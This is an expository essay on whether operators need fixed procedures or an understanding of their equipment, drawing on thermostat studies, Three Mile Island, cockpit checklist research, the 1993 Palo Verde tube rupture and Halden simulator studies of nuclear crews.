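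Even experts seem to think little about how devices work inside. In *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions*, Kieras (1985) reports that when he asked experts and non-experts to describe a piece of equipment in front of them, both talked more about how to operate it than about how it worked inside. When he asked students directly about the insides of everyday devices, their accounts were sketchy and inconsistent, especially for complicated devices such as televisions, but they agreed well on how to operate them.

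### Useful mistakes and unnoticed gaps

People can infer sensible actions from a false model. One example is the valve theory of the thermostat, in which a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Kempton thought that this theory led people to act sensibly in several ways. They turn the dial up in colder weather, which is often right because the draughtier rooms get colder. They set it high for a while when they come in from the cold, which works because the walls and their clothes are still cold when the air reaches its usual temperature. They also infer that a lower setting at night uses less fuel.

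Someone can understand how a thermostat works and still be wrong about whether turning it down at night saves energy. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who understood that the thermostat switches the furnace on and off, insisted that doing so saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the morning. He had overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls.

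This is a weaker defence of false models than it first appears. The husband's mistake did not follow from his theory, and a believer in the valve theory could equally argue that she would have to open the valve wider in the morning. A person who holds the true theory may also still turn up the dial when cold. The lesson is closer to Kieras's, that the husband knew how one part worked but not the next part, which his question depended on. Kempton noted that such a gap is easy to fill by adding a fact about heat loss, while someone with the valve theory has to abandon it and start again.

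People are reluctant to do that. Kempton's clearest believer in valves, a man he calls Bill, had heard his parents' furnace turn itself on and off during the night. He concluded that theirs must be a more sophisticated kind. Talking to Kempton brought him close to the true theory, but seven months later he said that he had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before. It kept him comfortable, so nothing prompted him to change his mind. (Many people may not use any theory of their heating from one day to the next. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* recorded the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls.)

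Bill told Kempton that he was ignorant about thermostats, but most people overestimate how well they understand devices. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on this tendency, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain how the things worked.

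People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise say that adults judge their knowledge of procedures much more accurately. Perhaps people confuse the two kinds of knowledge. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks how a speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry sound. People who can operate something easily may therefore feel that they understand it. They may also mistake what they could look up for what they know, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that search engines and AI systems will make that worse.

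Zips are very different from reactors, and professionals who have taken exams on their equipment may judge their own understanding more accurately than these participants did. But if the same illusion affects them, it weakens the case for letting operators decide when they understand a system well enough to depart from the steps. The tenant's neighbour may not know where his knowledge of boilers stops, whereas a tenant who has only the card knows that it is all she has. Kieras and Bovair dealt with this problem by making everyone in the model group pass a quiz, which few employers do for the machines their staff already use.

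### A test on a realistic system

The experiments provide reasonably good evidence that a small, relevant device model helps beginners work out, remember and shorten procedures on a simple machine. They provide much less evidence about trained people operating a complicated machine that can hurt someone. The phaser bank had ten situations, and the lights revealed most of the faults. The last test came only about a week after the training. Wrong guesses also carried no penalty, which favours people who learn by trial and error.

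A better test would use a simulator of a real system, perhaps a hospital ventilator, and trainees who are about to work with one. Everyone would learn the same procedures and train for the same number of hours, but they would spend the last few hours differently:

- One group would practise the procedures further.
- One would learn the reason for each step, in a sentence or two.
- One would learn a device model that connects the controls to the patient's breathing, and pass a quiz on it.
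- One would study the physiology of breathing without reference to the controls, as a check on whether any extra lesson would do.

Six months later they would all return to the simulator and face faults, only some of which had a procedure. In a few cases every step would go smoothly but the simulated patient would still get too little oxygen. The researchers would score the patient's outcome and count how often someone skipped a necessary step or gave up on equipment that still worked.

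If fixed steps are enough, the group with extra practice should do best on the faults that have a procedure and only slightly worse on the rest. If operators need a model of the device, the third group should do best on faults without a procedure and notice more often that the patient is short of oxygen. The second group may be the most interesting, because reasons are much easier to teach than mechanisms. If it did as well as the third, much of what people want from a device model could be written on the card.

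The trial would need about 90 people in each group, or 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people who rescue the patient, at the usual significance level. Kieras and Bovair's second experiment had five per group. Airlines might find it easier than hospitals to recruit 360 people, since pilots already have to return to the simulator regularly and often have gaps in their understanding of the flight computers.

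## How a procedure can fail without anyone noticing

A flashing light told people using the *Star Trek* panel that they had succeeded. Real equipment often gives no such signal, and an operator who has carried out every step correctly has no particular reason to check whether the procedure worked.

### Routes to silent failure

The tenant's pipes froze in December because the pump had seized. This is an example of a *false entry condition*, since the steps on her card worked only if the pump did. The landlord had not thought to print that condition. A procedure's steps often reveal a false entry condition, as when no flame appears because the gas is off, but none of the steps on her card tested the pump.

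Suppose the landlord now fits a green lamp to show that the pump is running. The electrician connects it to the pump's power supply, which is easiest to reach, so the lamp lights whenever the pump has power, even if the pump cannot turn. The lamp is a *substitute indicator*, an instrument that shows something that usually accompanies what matters. Most instruments are substitutes to some degree, and they do little harm as long as the two things nearly always occur together. But if the pump seizes while it still has power, the lamp stays lit and hides the fault the landlord wanted it to detect.

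An earlier job can also leave the system in a *hidden state*. A plumber might shut the valve to the radiators to replace one, then leave without reopening it. When the tenant relights the boiler weeks later, her card does not mention the valve because nobody normally touches it.

Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe how an unnoticed switch setting can bring down an airliner. In their scenario, maintenance staff have left the cabin pressure selector on manual. Before departure the first officer reads out "Pressurization?" and the captain answers "Set" after looking at a different knob on the same panel. After take-off he answers "Checked" because he remembers seeing a gauge needle off zero. The cabin is holding some pressure, but not enough to keep people alive higher up. A horn then sounds to warn of thin air in the cabin. The pilots have forgotten that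 it has this meaning and know it only as the warning that an aircraft is not ready for take-off, which makes no sense in mid-air. They lose consciousness before they understand the problem.

Similarly, after a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, on 14 August 2005, its automatic systems flew it along its programmed route until it ran out of fuel over Greece.

The captain in the scenario also made a *recited check*, giving the right answer without making sure it was true. Berman and Dismukes saw this on real flights. One captain answered "Closed" to the question about doors while looking into his flight bag, although a light on the overhead panel showed that a cargo door was open. The first officer caught the error. Another captain said that an air supply was on while looking straight at its switch, which was off. Telling him to look would not have helped, because he did look and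 saw what he expected.

Finally, somebody may have changed the system since the steps were written. If the landlord adds a timer that switches the heating off at midnight, turning the knob to ON no longer keeps the heating on all night. The tenant can relight the boiler and feel a warm radiator, but the house may still freeze after midnight.

Airlines have a version of this problem when they fly slightly different models of the same aircraft. On a few of one airline's 737s, the first officer had to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after starting the engines. Berman and Dismukes describe a flight on which the first officer missed this step, perhaps out of habit from flying the more common model. The crew then went through two checklists that both covered the setting, and neither pilot noticed the mistake.

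A device model protects people from some of these failures better than others. A tenant who knew where the electrician had connected the green lamp would know not to rely on it. But a device model probably wouldn't have helped the captain who had his head in his bag, since he presumably already understood cargo doors well.

### Three Mile Island

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, procedures failed in several of these ways at once. In that type of reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with a cushion of steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank lets some steam out.

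At four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Within seconds, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. When the pressure fell, the control system cut the current to the solenoid, the electromagnet that worked the valve, and a light in the control room went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether current was reaching the solenoid. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for about two hours and twenty minutes.

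Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing fresh water into the system. Within minutes the operators cut the flow back because the pressurizer was filling up. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, since without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes very hard to control. But the pressurizer was filling while the system as a whole was losing water. The pressure had dropped so low that water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve. No instrument in the control room showed how much water covered the core.

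The written procedures did not correct the mistake. Technical staff of the commission that investigated the accident found that the applicable part of the plant's procedure gave no criterion for stopping the emergency injection of water, although the version trainees used on the simulator did. The operators also set aside the procedure for a loss of coolant, because an alarm that would have distinguished that accident from others had not sounded.

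The pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve was hot, which was further evidence that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually hot and the operators discounted the reading. Someone had also left two valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators, probably after a test two days earlier, and the crew took eight minutes to discover it. This made little difference to the damage, but it distracted the crew when they had little attention to spare.

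### Rote rule-following or a wrong mental model?

On one reading, the operators were following rules by rote. They cut the water when the pressurizer filled, as they had learned to do. They compared the alarms with the signs of a loss-of-coolant accident and dropped the procedure for that accident when one sign was missing. The pressurizer rule also had an entry condition, that water was not boiling elsewhere in the system. People who had learned the rule without this condition could hardly notice when it was no longer met.

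*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, gives this reading some support. The commission called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and found that even senior operators lacked the depth of understanding to deal with such a confusing situation. The industry had concentrated on dramatic accidents, such as a huge pipe breaking, in which automatic equipment has to react before people can. Smaller failures develop more slowly and come in many combinations, and the commission concluded that dealing with them requires operators and supervisors who thoroughly understand how the plant works.

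On the other reading, the operators' problem was a wrong mental model. The procedure left them to decide when to cut back the emergency cooling water. They thought the level in the pressurizer showed how much water the whole system held, which is normally true, so they overrode automatic equipment that was working correctly. Someone who favours fixed steps could say that a firm rule about when to stop injecting water might have kept the pumps running without anyone needing to know why. The commission accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

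The low pressure is some reason to prefer the first reading, because adding too much water to a closed system should raise the pressure. A crew reasoning carefully from even a rough model of the plant would have had to explain this, and a leak is the obvious explanation. The rule about a full pressurizer probably influenced them more than any picture of the plant did. Still, over a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and few people reason carefully in those conditions.

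An earlier crew had also mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling in a similar incident. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, described their mistake in a memorandum. He warned that it could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged that operators receive clear instructions, but they received none. As with the control rods at Chernobyl, someone understood the danger, but the operators did not learn of it.

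The history of the memorandum makes it hard to blame the accident on a few poor operators. The commission thought that "operator error", the explanation some other investigations gave, did not reach the fundamental causes, though its own preface calls inappropriate actions by operators and those supervising them the major cause. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures.

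The clear instruction the engineer wanted would probably have been the easiest way to prevent this particular accident. It would have helped less with the next unusual combination of small failures, which is why the commission also wanted operators to understand the plant. The industry later rewrote its emergency procedures.

### How much to trust an indicator

Even an indicator that measures the right thing misses some failures and gives some false alarms. Suppose a landlord's tenants relight their boilers 1,000 times, and in ten cases the house stays cold. Each boiler has a red warning lamp that lights in half of the failures and in 1% of the successful attempts.

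| | Lamp lights | Lamp stays dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House stays cold | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| House warms up | about 10 | about 980 | 990 |
| Total | about 15 | about 985 | 1,000 |

Five failures go undetected, and about two warnings in three are false. If the lamp stays dark, a tenant's chance of a cold house falls only from one in 100 to about one in 200.

In general, if a procedure fails in a fraction *f* of its uses, and its indicator catches a fraction *c* of the failures and gives a false alarm in a fraction *a* of the good runs, then the share of alarms that are false is

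*a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + *cf*].

Improving a procedure can make a larger share of its warnings false. If the landlord improves his card so that only one relighting in 1,000 fails, the same lamp will still give about ten false warnings per 1,000 relightings, but it will catch a real failure only once in every 2,000. About 95% of its warnings will then be false. Tenants will conclude from experience that the lamp means nothing, which will be nearly true.

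They should still act on it. Feeling a radiator takes a minute, and a burst pipe can ruin a floor. In the original example, fifteen minutes of checking would uncover five cold houses. The operators at Three Mile Island should also have acted on the hot pipe, because they could stop a leak through the relief valve by closing a second valve. When they finally did, the leak stopped.

An indicator's average detection rate can also hide which faults it misses. If the red lamp catches half of all failures, it might have an even chance of detecting each kind of fault, or it might always detect a dead burner and never detect a seized pump. In the second case, the landlord could watch it catch dead burners for years and grow more confident in it without learning whether it detects seized pumps.

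### Emergencies that do not look like the drill

The same problem affects tests of people. An airline tests whether its pilots can handle an emergency by putting them in a simulator, where they usually face a standard version they have already practised. The airline then uses their score as a substitute for what they would do in a real emergency.

In a 2013 study, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 gave the correct response every time. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met before, the pilots frequently struggled or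 made critical errors.

The pilots already knew the right responses, so a lack of steps can't explain the result. Geven's explanation is that they had not practised recognising an emergency in its many forms. If an engine always fails at the same moment of the take-off run in a drill, for example, pilots can learn to respond to the timing as much as to the failure. In a real failure they have to judge whether the procedure's entry condition is true, which they never had to do in the drill. Swissair's smoke exercises, in which the smoke usually cleared, had a similar weakness.

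This is some of the best evidence for the view that operators mainly need judgement about when the steps apply, because it comes from professionals in a realistic simulator, unlike most of the experiments on device models. But 18 pilots is a small group, and the unfamiliar versions may have been harder for reasons other than surprise. The experiment also did not compare pilots who understood the aircraft well with those who understood it poorly, so a better mental model might have helped too. Williams also noticed that some pilots became flustered, and he pointed out that predictable drills give people no practice in staying calm.

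Casner advised airlines to vary the exercises and sometimes take pilots by surprise. That would also make the scores more informative, because if every pilot passes a test, the airline cannot tell from it who needs more training.

### Watching crews use checklists

A checklist is supposed to catch what people forget. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that investigators attributed 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a task that was critical to the flight, and the checklist did not catch the omission. Because these cases were all accidents, they cannot show how often checklists work. Dekker made the same objection to counting violations in crashes.

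Berman therefore watched crews on 60 ordinary flights from the spare seat in the cockpit. Nearly all the flights were with two large airlines, one American and one foreign. He tried to record every deviation from procedure, however small, and whether anyone caught it. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, use the word "deviation" rather than "error" because some deviations were sensible. For instance, pilots are supposed to announce when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude. They omitted this or did it late about 140 times, sometimes because they were busy talking to air traffic control.

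He recorded 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring, and 314 concerned the flying procedures that checklists and monitoring are meant to protect. The crews caught only 18% of all the deviations, and the share varied widely by type.

| Deviation | Times seen | Times caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
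| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Aircraft system wrongly set | 62 | 32 |
| Required announcement late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Two-stage check done in one stage | 48 | 1 |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 |

In the two-stage check, a pilot first sets the controls from memory, moving across the panel in a fixed pattern, and then goes through the printed list to confirm that each is right. In 48 cases one or both pilots skipped all or part of the first stage and set the controls while reading the list. Everything on the list could still be set correctly, but nobody had checked it twice, and the pilots missed anything that belonged only to the first stage.

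Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews catch the deviations with conspicuous results. A wrong autopilot entry may turn the aircraft the wrong way, and a controller who hears a wrong altitude will probably object. But when a pilot leaves out a verification, the flight usually continues as if he had made it, so the missing safeguard goes unnoticed. A crew can omit half its checks for years before one of them would have caught a problem.

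Dismukes and Berman point out that crews had an enormous number of opportunities for error, and they put the error rate per opportunity at probably well under 1%. At one airline, the ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, each of which could go wrong in several ways. In the flights they analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening the safeguards, and 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or heading. Other researchers have reported that crews caught 36% of errors on real flights and 63% in a simulator, though Berman probably recorded more trivial errors than they did. He was also the only observer, and he could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed a colleague's mistake or had decided not to mention it.

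The study found many deviations on ordinary flights, which supports part of what Dekker believed, but it did not test whether they are equally common before accidents. It also found that crews broke a stop rule on eight approaches. The aircraft was not properly set up in time, and the crew continued towards the runway instead of climbing away as the rule required.

### Making failure visible

One remedy is to write the expected result beside each step, so that the operator has something to compare with what happens. The landlord's card might then look like this:

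| Step | What you should find |
|---|---|
| Turn the knob to OFF and wait five minutes | No flame in the window and no smell of gas |
| Turn to PILOT, push in and press the red button | A small flame within three tries |
| Hold for thirty seconds, then let go | The flame stays lit |
| Turn to ON with the thermostat turned up | The main burner lights |
| Wait half an hour | The radiator furthest from the boiler is hot |

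Below the table he could print his stop rule, which is that if the tenant finds anything else, she should turn the knob to OFF and phone the number on the card. She still doesn't need to know about thermocouples, but she can now notice several failures that she would have missed with the old card. At Three Mile Island, a similar entry for the relief valve could have stated that after the valve closes, the pressure should stop falling and the pipe below the valve should cool. Operators could then have checked those signs as well as the light.

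The expected result also has to be specific. On one checklist that Berman observed, the correct answer for the hydraulics was "Set and checked", which covered both the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front. Some pilots looked only at the switches before giving the full answer, probably without realising they had left anything out. Two separate items, with the expected pressure listed beside the second, would make the gauges harder to miss.

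A second reading helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. If the landlord adds another red lamp that also catches half the failures, and the two lamps miss failures independently, only a quarter of the cold houses will escape both, or about 2.5 in the 1,000 relightings instead of five. If both lamps depend on the same sensor, the second one adds nothing. (Independent lamps also give nearly twice as many false alarms between them, so somebody has to be willing to check.)

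Aviation relies on this kind of backup for the flaps, the surfaces that give the wings enough lift at low speed. The crew sets them, a checklist confirms them, and a warning sounds if the aircraft starts its take-off run without them set. On 20 August 2008 an airliner took off from Madrid without its flaps set for take-off, and the warning did not sound. Dismukes and Berman list two similar American accidents, in 1987 and 1988. A warning system can also fail silently, and the failure may go unnoticed until someone forgets the flaps.

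A second person is an independent check only if she looks for herself and is willing to speak up. In the flights Berman studied, captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations made by the first officer at the controls, while first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1% of their captains' deviations. The first officers may have noticed some deviations without mentioning them.

Berman and Dismukes also recommend pointing at each control while answering a checklist item, as they saw one pilot do. This draws both pilots' eyes to the control and slows the check down a little. They expect little from telling crews to follow procedures as written. Because people find it tedious to check something twice within a few minutes, Berman and Dismukes want airlines to remove needless repetition and explain why the remaining double checks are there. They think operators are more likely to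 carry out even a routine step if they know the reason for it.

The most useful check is usually whether the whole procedure achieved its purpose. A hot radiator confirms that the gas, burner, pump and valves are all working, along with any part the landlord forgot to mention. This check is also harder to pass by merely completing the steps. Organisations need such checks as much as operators do. The President's Commission complained that the nuclear industry equated meeting the regulations with safety, and Ontario risked the same mistake by counting completed surgical checklists.

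It can be difficult or slow to check whether a procedure has achieved its purpose. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to know whether water covered the core, but they had no instrument that showed this. With manioc, it takes years to find out. Even when the tenant feels that the radiator is hot, she can't tell that the new timer will switch the heating off at midnight. To catch that, she should relight the boiler the day before she leaves and feel the radiator again in the morning.

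## Should operators depart from a procedure that does not fit?

A tenant who doubts her instruction card can turn off the gas and phone the landlord, but a reactor crew can't make the reactor safe just by shutting it down. Dropping the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat for days. The crew still has to cool it, lower the pressure and deal with whatever broke. They use written emergency procedures to do this, and if a procedure does not fit, they must either follow it anyway or depart from it.

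### Emergency procedures that need no diagnosis

Before 1979 the nuclear industry relied on event-based procedures, so the crew had to diagnose an accident before choosing the procedure for it. If the diagnosis was wrong, the steps could be wrong too. At Three Mile Island the crew could not work out which procedure applied. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) quotes one of those operators, who later said that nobody should have to face a situation that an engineer had not already analysed.

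After the accident the industry moved to symptom-based procedures, in which instrument readings determine the steps. According to NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* (2013), a training text from the American regulator, these cover a much wider range of possible accidents, including some that the plants were not designed to withstand. The change took years. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, plants were ordered in December 1982 to submit plans for upgraded procedures. NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (April 1987) reported that many utilities were still developing and using the new procedures inadequately.

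The check for a broken steam generator tube shows how procedures work. In a pressurised-water reactor, radioactive water from the core runs through thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system, where some valves open to the air. The crew then needs to isolate that steam generator, or shut it off from the rest of the plant. A simplified version of the check, based on the one at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, has four parts.

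| Part of the step | In this case |
|---|---|
| Reading to check | The radiation monitors on the steam side |
| Expected response | No monitor is in alarm |
| If the crew gets that response | Go on to the next check |
| If the crew does not get it | Go to the procedure for a broken tube |

The last row is a *transition*, a move from one procedure to another. If every check gives the expected response, the crew moves to the procedure for an ordinary reactor shutdown. If no specific procedure fits, they use a *functional recovery procedure*, which lets them restore basic functions such as cooling without identifying the fault.

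These procedures still involve diagnosis, but engineers did most of the reasoning in advance, and the crew only has to match readings. Massaiu quotes the owners of Westinghouse reactors, who wrote that under this system "the operator responds to the changing states rather than controlling the plant".

### Palo Verde

At 4:34 on the morning of 14 March 1993, a tube broke in one of the two steam generators at Palo Verde's Unit 2 and began to leak about 910 litres a minute. The operators saw the pressure and water level fall, and a radiation monitor on the steam line triggered an alarm. Several of the operators suspected a broken tube before they shut the reactor down at 4:47, according to NRC (1993), the report of the inspection team that interviewed the crew.

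The alarm cleared about a minute after the shutdown, probably because the monitor had been detecting nitrogen-16, a radioactive form of nitrogen that a running reactor produces and that quickly decays. When the crew reached the check for a broken tube, no monitor was in alarm. An automatic safety signal had closed the pipes that fed two of the other monitors. The last one, on the condenser exhaust, was reading far too low, and its alarm was set to protect people beyond the site boundary rather than to detect a leak early.

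The crew went through the diagnostic chart twice. Both times it led to the procedure for an ordinary shutdown, which they could not use because the water level in the pressurizer was below 10%. At 5:02 they switched to the functional recovery procedure.

That procedure also contained a check for a broken tube. The crew did this check, found no alarm and moved on. Within about five minutes, two independent monitors were in alarm. The crew now had clear evidence of a broken tube, but the rules did not let them repeat a completed step or diagnose the accident again until they had finished functional recovery.

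| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:34 | Tube breaks |
| 4:47 | Crew shuts the reactor down |
| 5:02 | Crew begins functional recovery |
| About 5:30 | Two monitors go into alarm |
| 6:24 | Crew finishes functional recovery and returns to the diagnostic chart |
| 6:45 | Crew enters the procedure for a broken tube |
| About 7:00 | A new shift takes over |
| 7:28 | Crew isolates the steam generator |

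If the crew had been free to act on the alarms, they could have entered the right procedure more than an hour earlier. The procedures account for only part of the delay, because managers also chose to change shifts before isolating the steam generator. They wanted a fresh crew and judged that the plant was stable.

NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993) blames a "snapshot" method, which required operators to answer each question from the readings at that moment and ignore trends and earlier alarms. The general guidelines for this type of reactor called for a check for "activity in the steam plant", meaning radioactivity. Palo Verde's staff changed this to a check for alarms without fully examining when the alarms would sound. The reactor's manufacturer reviewed the result and did not notice the difference either. Simulator training hid the problem because a radiation alarm always sounded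 within two or three minutes of a simulated break.

The crew's caution was understandable. They told the inspectors that if they were wrong about the tube, leaving the procedure might make a different accident worse. They also suspected other causes, including equipment they had put into service that night and a relief valve with a hot pipe below it. By the calculation used for Dekker's double bind, a crew who thought wrongly leaving the procedure would do nine times as much harm as wrongly following it should have left only if they were more than 90% sure that it did not fit.

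They also acted on their suspicion by taking precautions that had little downside. Before the shutdown, the assistant shift supervisor had an operator carry out part of the procedure for a small tube leak, setting valves so that contaminated steam could not escape directly into the air. The inspectors thought such early actions may have prevented a release. They concluded that no radioactivity left the site, although the long delay let more of it into the steam system.

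Accounts differ on whether this crew departed from the rules. Massaiu describes their move to functional recovery as an innovative action that gave them another chance to diagnose the accident. The inspectors called the move procedurally correct, because the rules required it when the chart identified no specific procedure. The inspectors relied on interviews and plant records, so Palo Verde is better evidence of the drawbacks of following procedures than of the results of departing from them.

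### Three views of the same procedures

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) distinguished three views of what symptom-based procedures are for, and Massaiu developed these views further.

| | Complete guidance | Strict adherence is good enough | Support for a knowledgeable crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the procedures provide | Detailed steps for every situation | Detailed steps that prevent core damage, though not always the best response | A systematic approach that the crew has to fit to the accident |
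| Acting outside the steps | Only where a step asks for it | Undesirable, because it could make core damage more likely | Sometimes necessary |
| What to do when crews have acted outside the steps | Rewrite the procedure | Retrain the crews to follow it | Train crews to make such decisions well |

What happened at Palo Verde partly supports all three views. Its managers responded as a believer in complete guidance would, by revising the faulty check so that crews would consider rising trends and recent alarms, although it took an accident to reveal the gap. By November, according to Wong (1993), the plant was talking with the regulator about a programme to rewrite its emergency procedures.

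Those who think strict adherence is good enough can point to the outcome, since the inspectors held that functional recovery, though slow, ensured the actions necessary to protect the public. To refute this view, one would have to show that strict crews come closer to damaging the core. Showing that they take longer does little to refute it, because its supporters already accept delay to avoid something worse.

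In support of the third view, most of the operators had concluded early on that a tube had probably broken, but they had to wait until the procedure led them to the same diagnosis.

According to the NRC's training text, American law lets a senior licensed operator depart from the plant's licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency if the public's safety requires it and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. The plant needs no permission beforehand but must tell the NRC within an hour. This provision helps a crew who can see that following the rules would cause harm, but it offers less to a crew like Palo Verde's, who had a safe but slow procedure and a theory they could not confirm.

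### What the procedures left out

Roth and colleagues wanted to know whether operators need to do more than read and carry out each step of a procedure. Two plants agreed to add two difficult accidents to their regular simulator training. In one, reactor water leaked into a system used to cool the reactor after shutdown. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve was leaking. Each plant ran its own version of both accidents with up to 11 crews, for a total of 38 cases.

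The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for *extra-procedural actions*, deliberate actions that the step in force did not call for. They found six kinds of situation in which following the steps was not enough:

- The crew had to find and isolate a leak, but the step did not explain how.
- A procedure with relevant instructions existed, but the crew could not reach it through the transitions.
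- The crew had to decide whether a change in the readings meant a new fault or was the effect of something they or the automatic equipment had done.
- A step was inappropriate in the circumstances.
- The crew was going round in a loop, or moving too slowly, and needed another route through the procedures.
- The crew had to weigh one safety goal against another before starting a safety system.

The fourth kind arose after crews had restored the water supply to the steam generators. They then had to return to their earlier procedure, but some of its steps would have cut off the reactor's cooling again. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. The engineers who wrote the procedures had foreseen the problem and had noted in their background document that operators would need to use judgement.

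Crews could also get this judgement wrong. One step called for a safety system that pumps water into the reactor, and crews could reasonably skip that step if the falling readings came only from their own cooling of the plant. Two crews initially decided that their cooling alone explained the readings, when the relief valve was leaking.

At the other plant, the procedure contained a caution allowing the crew to start the safety system if conditions "degraded". Starting it would have made up for the leak but might have delayed restoring the water supply. Most crews did not realise that they had this choice, and few seem to have considered the trade-off. The majority let conditions get worse until the procedure gave more explicit instructions. Evidently, a procedure that allows operators to use their judgement does not ensure that they will.

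Most crews handled the accidents well, but in each scenario at least one crew (about one in ten) struggled to identify the source of the problem and take the right action. The third view depends on crews who can be trusted to reason their way through such gaps, and one in ten is a high failure rate for a nuclear plant. But the accidents were unusually hard, and these crews also had procedures in front of them, so the failures do not show that stricter adherence would have helped.

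Roth and colleagues showed that the procedures have gaps, and argued that similar gaps would arise in other accidents. They could not show how common the gaps are, because they had chosen accidents likely to expose them. They also did not compare crews who stuck to the procedures with crews who abandoned them. Most crews kept working through the steps while they looked for the leak, and found that balancing the two was one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

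### The Halden crews

Massaiu's review covers three later studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full simulator of a pressurised-water reactor.

| Crews | Where they came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | One Swedish plant | Nine left the prescribed path in a scenario based on Palo Verde |
| 5 | Three American plants | Stricter crews did worse |
| 6 | The same Swedish plant | About 60% of extra-procedural actions had good effects |

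The first study was meant to test how well safety analysts could predict what crews would do. Many analysts assumed that crews would follow the procedures strictly, and for standard accidents this was more or less right. In the harder version of the broken-tube accident, crews had no radiation readings to lead them to the correct procedure, but nine of the 14 reasoned their way to it anyway. In this and another difficult scenario, most crews who made their own decisions met the researchers' time limits, while crews who followed the steps literally usually missed them.

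Many people in the field were surprised, but some attributed the result to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures. The second study therefore used American crews, who have a reputation for strictness. These crews also acted outside the procedures, though to very different degrees. One crew searched the documents for a passage that would justify switching off heaters that were hindering their work, while crews from other plants simply switched them off.

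The crews that followed procedures most strictly had trouble in places the researchers had not planned. In one scenario, a crew had to send someone to measure radiation in a pipe, and he asked them to open a valve so that there would be something to measure. The crew waited for the procedure to call for the valve, forgot about it and never got the reading. Strict crews were also not consistently faster at the main actions.

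In a third scenario, the steam generators lost their water supply. The two strict crews depended on emergency injection to cool the reactor for 137 and 118 minutes, compared with 57, 73 and 96 minutes for the other three crews. Both strict crews, and none of the others, also cooled the system too far, which can put dangerous stress on the reactor vessel. Overcooling is a more serious result than a missed time limit because strict adherence is supposed to prevent that danger.

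The third study counted every action that six Swedish crews took outside the procedures. About 60% of these actions had good consequences for the plant. Crews that took more of them did not perform better or worse overall, but crews that performed better had more success with them. The researchers attributed the bad decisions to weak engineering knowledge, including of how heat and steam behave, and to unfamiliarity with how the plant responds in different accidents. If that explanation is right, telling crews they may depart from the procedures will help little unless they also learn more about the plant.

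The 60% figure is not enough to tell whether the departures did more good than harm. If the other 40% were all harmful, and each harmful action did one and a half times as much harm as each good one did good, the two would cancel out. Some of the 40% may have made no difference, which would strengthen the case for departing, but a single disastrous mistake could outweigh all the good decisions.

### Did strictness cause the trouble?

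Massaiu concludes that crews that followed procedures more strictly performed worse, but poor performance may also make a crew stricter. He notes that less proficient crews often fall back on following the steps mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. If that explains their strictness, ordering a weak crew to be flexible might make its decisions worse. Five crews are too few to separate the effect of strictness from the effect of ability.

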